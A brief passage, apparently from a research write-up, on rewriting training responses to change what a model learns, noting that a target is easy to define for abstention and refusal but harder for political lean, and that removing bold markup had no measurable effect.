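Rewriting also requires knowing what a better response would be, which is simple for abstention and refusal but harder for a political lean. Even a simple change can fail. Rosser and Lee altered responses in a similar way by removing bold markup, and this had no measurable effect. When rewriting does work, it shows what the new responses can teach the model, which may be quite different from what the original responses taught it.
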